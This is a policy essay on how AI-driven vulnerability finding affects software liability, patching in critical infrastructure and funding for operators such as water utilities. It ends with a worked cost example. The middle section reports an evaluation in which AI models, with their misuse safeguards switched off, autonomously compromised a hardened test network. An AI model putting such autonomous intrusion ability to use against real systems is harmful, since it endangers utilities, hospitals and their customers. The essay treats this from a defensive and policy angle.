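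Cheaper tools may also change what courts expect. Under a well-known American test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Any effect on courts is an inference, because neither EU law discussed here mentions AI scanning, and there doesn't seem to be a court ruling on whether a software maker must use it.

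If checking a release would reduce the chance of a $2 million loss by one percentage point, the check is worth $20,000. A company may reasonably skip a manual audit that costs $80,000. But if an AI scan costs $5,000 and produces 45 reports that each take three hours to assess at $100 an hour, the total is $18,500, and skipping the scan looks careless. With 100 reports, the total rises to $35,000, and the company can again defend skipping it. The legal standard could therefore depend as much on how many useless reports a scanner produces as on how many flaws it finds.

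A court could hold a company responsible for failing to use cheap AI scanners even if few of its competitors use them. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that could have warned the crews, although most owners hadn't yet installed them.

In the EU, a manufacturer can avoid liability for a defect if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it, although member states can restrict this defence. For software that the manufacturer can still update, the test may include knowledge that became available well after the day of sale. Manufacturers will find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered a flaw if a widely available model can find it in an afternoon.

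That would give manufacturers a strong reason to keep scanning software they have already sold. It could also make a company liable for a flaw that no reasonable programmer would have noticed when the company wrote the code, so courts will have to decide how quickly a company must adopt a better tool. A large vendor could presumably do so within weeks, while a small firm whose product runs in thousands of old devices might need much longer.

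## Getting safer software into power, water and hospital systems

Power companies, water utilities and hospitals buy most of their software, much of it built into equipment, so they benefit from better code only when somebody delivers, tests and installs it. A supplier can fix a flaw in an afternoon, but a pump controller with that flaw may run the old code for another ten years.

### From a supplier's fix to an operator's machine

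NIST's guide to securing industrial control systems puts the life of such equipment at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for ordinary computers. In a 2022 notice, the FBI said that medical device hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years.

If operators replace equipment evenly over 15 years, only a third of it will have been replaced five years after suppliers start selling a safer version. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin in December 2027. Even if every device sold after that were flawless, the last of the older ones would stay in use until late 2042 and would depend on patches until then.

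A patch may have to pass through several companies. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL as an example. The fix was simple, and makers of web servers quickly adopted it. But makers of industrial control systems had built those web servers into their own products, so they had to rebuild and test their software before customers could install the fix. This took weeks, and products whose makers had gone out of business were never fixed. AI makes it easier to write a patch for an abandoned product, but someone still needs the source code and a way to load the patch onto the device, and must be willing to take responsibility if it fails.

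The operator then has to find a time to install the patch. A bank can often move its work to a spare server, while a water plant with one treatment line has to stop the line or run it by hand. If the equipment affects safety, the supplier may also have to repeat tests or certification. An operator that installs the patch without the supplier's approval may lose the supplier's support.

Some operators don't know what systems they own. The credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in March 2017, and its staff spent a few days patching but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it two months later and took records on about 148 million people. Auditors had earlier told Equifax to keep an accurate inventory and automate its patching, but it had finished neither. Equifax had a security executive and an IT department, which most water utilities can't afford.

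Hospitals had a similar problem with the WannaCry attack of 2017. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the infected hospitals had not installed it. The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. It also found that most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so they could have received the patch.

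Comparable figures for patch delay in each sector are scarce. A UK government survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The survey covers businesses in general, and a policy doesn't show how quickly they actually install updates. Mandatory standards for North America's high-voltage grid require operators to check for new patches at least every 35 days. Operators then have another 35 days to install a relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way, so they can comply and still leave a patch uninstalled for months.

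In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), Siemens Energy claims that AI can exploit a vulnerability in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover. Siemens Energy sells equipment and services to utilities, so it stands to gain if they worry about this gap.

### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone argue that AI will first help well-resourced companies, which they call *leading-edge* organisations. These take the risk of attack seriously and can change their defences quickly. *Trailing-edge* organisations rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Large companies can also be trailing-edge, as Equifax was.

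Organisations that lag in technology still get some of the gain. If Google or Microsoft uses AI to remove flaws from a product, every customer who installs the update is safer. AI can also list an operator's equipment and watch its network for intruders, but someone has to fit those tools to each operator's mix of machines, which will be hardest for utilities without technical staff.

Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble because attackers had better targets. An attack for profit makes sense only if the chance of success times the payout is greater than the cost. Suppose an attempt takes $10,000 of skilled labour and succeeds one time in ten. The payout must then be more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the payout only has to be more than $5,000. A small utility could become a worthwhile target without having changed anything.

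The attacker's payout also says little about the damage. WannaCry brought in about $250,000 in ransom and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to relax two other limits on attacks, the shortage of skilled attackers and the fear of arrest. They also doubt that attackers will hold back to avoid provoking governments, because restraint gets harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows and because attackers misjudge the damage they will do. The group blamed for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

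An operator might still prefer to spend money only after an attack. Murphy and Stone think this will work badly if many organisations are hit at once, because they will all try to hire the same few experts. Replacing old systems can also take years, and customers suffer in the meantime. The paper relies on surveys and a handful of famous cases, so it explains why trailing-edge organisations are exposed better than it predicts how many more attacks they will face.

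### What has changed since 2025

Murphy and Stone presented their paper in August 2025, and AI has since become much better at attacking networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests this ability on simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, working without human help, had compromised AISI's hardest range in every completed run. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate way in.

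Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

These are not the costs of attacking a real company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that there was no security team watching, which might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. The missing security team matters a lot for a bank with staff on duty all night, but less for a small utility where nobody watches the network.

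Attackers have started using such tools too, though the evidence is recent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in early November that AI had made long-tolerated flaws much easier to exploit, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It said that AI had lowered attackers' costs and that none of the weaknesses they were exploiting was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is close to what Murphy and Stone predicted, and it means that ordinary precautions still work.

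Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* lists some of those precautions: regular updates, strict access control, and good records of network activity.

Two of the paper's technical premises look dated. It said that AI was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code, but AI can now translate small C programs into Rust for a few cents a line. This helps suppliers more than operators, who rarely have the source code. The paper also said that writing fixes was not the bottleneck, because vendors had issued fixes within the disclosure window for 96.9% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported. Since then, AI tools have generated more reports than open-source maintainers can handle, so operators now face delays in getting patches as well as in installing them.

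### The November outages

Faster patching is the obvious response to faster attacks, but a hurried patch can shut down the system it is meant to protect. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after the AISI result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to patch within hours.

In November 2026, a series of failures hit large organisations within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes the main ones.

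| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix, along with a failed server upgrade |
| 13 November | US air traffic, for more than four hours | A malfunction in the aviation agency's network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Some Apple services | An internal update |
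| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Officials differed |

The NSA said its network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not restart properly after urgent patching. The patches fixed serious flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The two explanations may describe the same work, since maintenance often includes patching.

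The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages had a common cause or came from a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The episode therefore doesn't show that AI-driven patching caused a wave of failures, but it does show how much disruption one faulty update or network malfunction can cause. Clayton's account suggests that haste can add to the risk.

An operator has to compare the risk of a bad patch with the risk of waiting. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 outage, and two weeks of testing would reduce that to 0.5%. Testing would save $1,500 on average. If an attack would cost $2 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack through that flaw during those two weeks is below 0.075%, or about 1 in 1,300. An operator might well wait to patch a machine with no outside connection, but not one that anybody on the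 internet can reach. A spare machine for testing and a reliable way to undo an update make it safer to patch quickly.

### Ways to pay for safer operations

Laws on software makers can produce safer equipment and more patches. Operators also need money, staff and a reason to install them.

| Measure | Who pays | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Operator duties | Operators, and usually their customers | Risk management, staff and faster repairs |
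| Incident reporting | Operators and the agencies that read the reports | Warnings for other operators |
| Rate recovery | Customers, through their bills | Equipment and services that a regulator approves |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | Mostly projects with a fixed end date |
| Shared defensive services | Taxpayers or a group of operators | Scanning, monitoring and experts' time |
| Early access to AI tools | AI companies, and whoever makes the repairs | Time to fix flaws before attackers find them |

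The EU's NIS2 directive covers operators in 18 sectors, including energy, drinking water and health. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and senior managers must approve the measures. For the most important operators, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It's too early to know whether NIS2 has prevented attacks. Governments had to put it into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 that hadn't fully done so. In ENISA's 2024 survey of organisations in the covered sectors, security took 9% of IT spending, up from about 7% two years earlier. NIS2 may have contributed to the rise, but higher spending doesn't prove that an operator is safer. About a third of the smaller firms surveyed said they could not get the extra money they needed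 to comply.

US water regulation shows how a legal requirement can go unmet when utilities lack money and there are too few inspectors. A 2018 law requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that over 70% of the utilities it had inspected since September 2023 were breaking basic requirements of the law. In 2023 the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections, but it withdrew the plan after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

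Some evidence suggests that voluntary security spending works better than compulsory spending. Murphy and Stone cite a 2014 study of healthcare organisations by Kwon and Johnson, in which voluntary investment before an attack was most strongly associated with good results. This isn't a strong argument against legal duties, because organisations that volunteer are probably better managed to begin with, and a law is mainly for those that would not otherwise act.

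*Incident reporting* lets one operator's bad experience protect others. NIS2 sets the same reporting deadlines for operators with significant incidents as the Cyber Resilience Act sets for manufacturers with severe ones. A 2022 US law requires critical infrastructure operators to report incidents within 72 hours, but CISA missed its 2025 deadline for the rule that would put this into effect. Reports have limited value if other operators can't act on them. Equifax, for example, was breached through a flaw that the government had warned it about.

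*Rate recovery* means that a regulator lets a utility charge its customers for an approved cost. Since 2023, US federal rules have let some electricity companies treat certain voluntary cybersecurity expenses as an investment. The companies recover the expense from customers over up to five years and earn a return on the part not yet recovered. Without such rules, a regulated company can often earn a profit on new equipment but not on the staff who maintain it. There is little public evidence of how much the rules have improved security, and customers may end up paying for expensive products that do less good than ordinary maintenance.

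*Public grants* can reach operators whose customers can't afford higher bills. A US programme set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local governments, mostly for local bodies. According to the Government Accountability Office, it had supported 839 projects with about $172 million by August 2024, or roughly $205,000 each. Those figures don't measure how many attacks the projects prevented. A utility can also use a grant to buy a new controller but have no one to update it after the money runs out.

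*Shared defensive services* spread the cost of experts over many operators. CISA scans US water utilities' internet connections for free and says that organisations using its scanning typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year. It doesn't compare them with similar organisations that never enrolled, so some might have improved anyway. Murphy and Stone recommend subsidised security audits for small organisations. An audit without help with repairs could leave a utility, like Equifax, with a list of known problems that nobody has fixed.

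The UK is testing AI in a shared defence centre for government bodies. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how AI will perform in real ones. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports an NCSC official's warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker can tolerate an AI agent that breaks things, but a water utility can't let one shut down its pumps by mistake.

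*Early access*, as in Project Glasswing, gives defenders a strong AI model before attackers have anything similar. AISI sees this gap as time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The article's title puts the gap at four months for models that anyone can download, though AISI cautioned that these models might not match the latest jumps in ability so quickly.

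Four months of early access is short for infrastructure. Suppose a supplier takes two months to find a flaw and write a patch, and operators install patches only at a yearly shutdown. If those shutdowns are spread evenly over the year, only a sixth of operators will install the patch in the two months that remain. Early access would help more if suppliers and operators agreed in advance on extra maintenance dates.

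### One water utility's choices

A hypothetical water utility has 5,000 customer connections, 12 staff and no programmers. Its customers pay an average of $600 a year. The utility's office computers update automatically, and the supplier of its treatment software still issues patches. But the company that made its 20 pump controllers has closed, so the controllers will get no more patches.

The utility starts with a free scan, which finds that a contractor's old remote connection leads to the pumps. It closes the connection, then arranges four maintenance days a year, when staff run the plant by hand while a contractor patches the treatment software. None of this requires new code for the controllers.

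Two larger projects remain. Separating the pump network from the office network would cost $40,000, or $4,000 a year over ten years without interest. Replacing the controllers would cost $300,000, or $30,000 a year on the same basis. Suppose a serious attack would cost the utility $400,000 and the town another $1.6 million. Separation would cut the annual chance of such an attack from 3% to 1.5%, and replacement would then cut it to 0.5%. The table also shows the results if AI makes attacks three times as likely at every stage.

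| Project | Cost per year | Saves the utility | Saves the utility and town together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the networks | $4,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Then replace the controllers | $30,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Separate the networks, attacks three times as likely | $4,000 | $18,000 | $90,000 |
| Then replace the controllers, attacks three times as likely | $30,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |

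The utility should separate its networks whether attacks stay at the original rate or triple, even if it cares only about its own losses. At the original rate, replacing the controllers early costs more than it saves. If attacks triple, early replacement becomes worthwhile for the town, but the utility would still lose $18,000 a year by paying for it alone.

A grant of $180,000 would close that gap. The utility could instead cover the whole replacement by raising bills by $6 a year, or 1%. This seems fair because its customers would suffer most of the damage from an attack, though a town with many poor households might still need the grant.

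Even if the utility were in the EU, NIS2 would probably not force the decision, because the directive generally excludes organisations this small, although governments can include some of them. An incident report from another town might alert the utility to problems with its controllers, but the utility would still need money to replace them. Early access to an AI model would do little directly for 12 people without source code. Giving that access to the supplier of the treatment software would help more.

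The utility also needs somebody to look after the new equipment. If ten similar utilities shared an engineer who cost $200,000 a year, each would pay $20,000, or $4 per connection. The engineer could keep the list of equipment, test patches on a spare controller and help choose the next supplier. A contract with five years of updates would cover only a third of a controller's 15-year life, so the utilities should ask for longer support and a right to the source code if the supplier closes.
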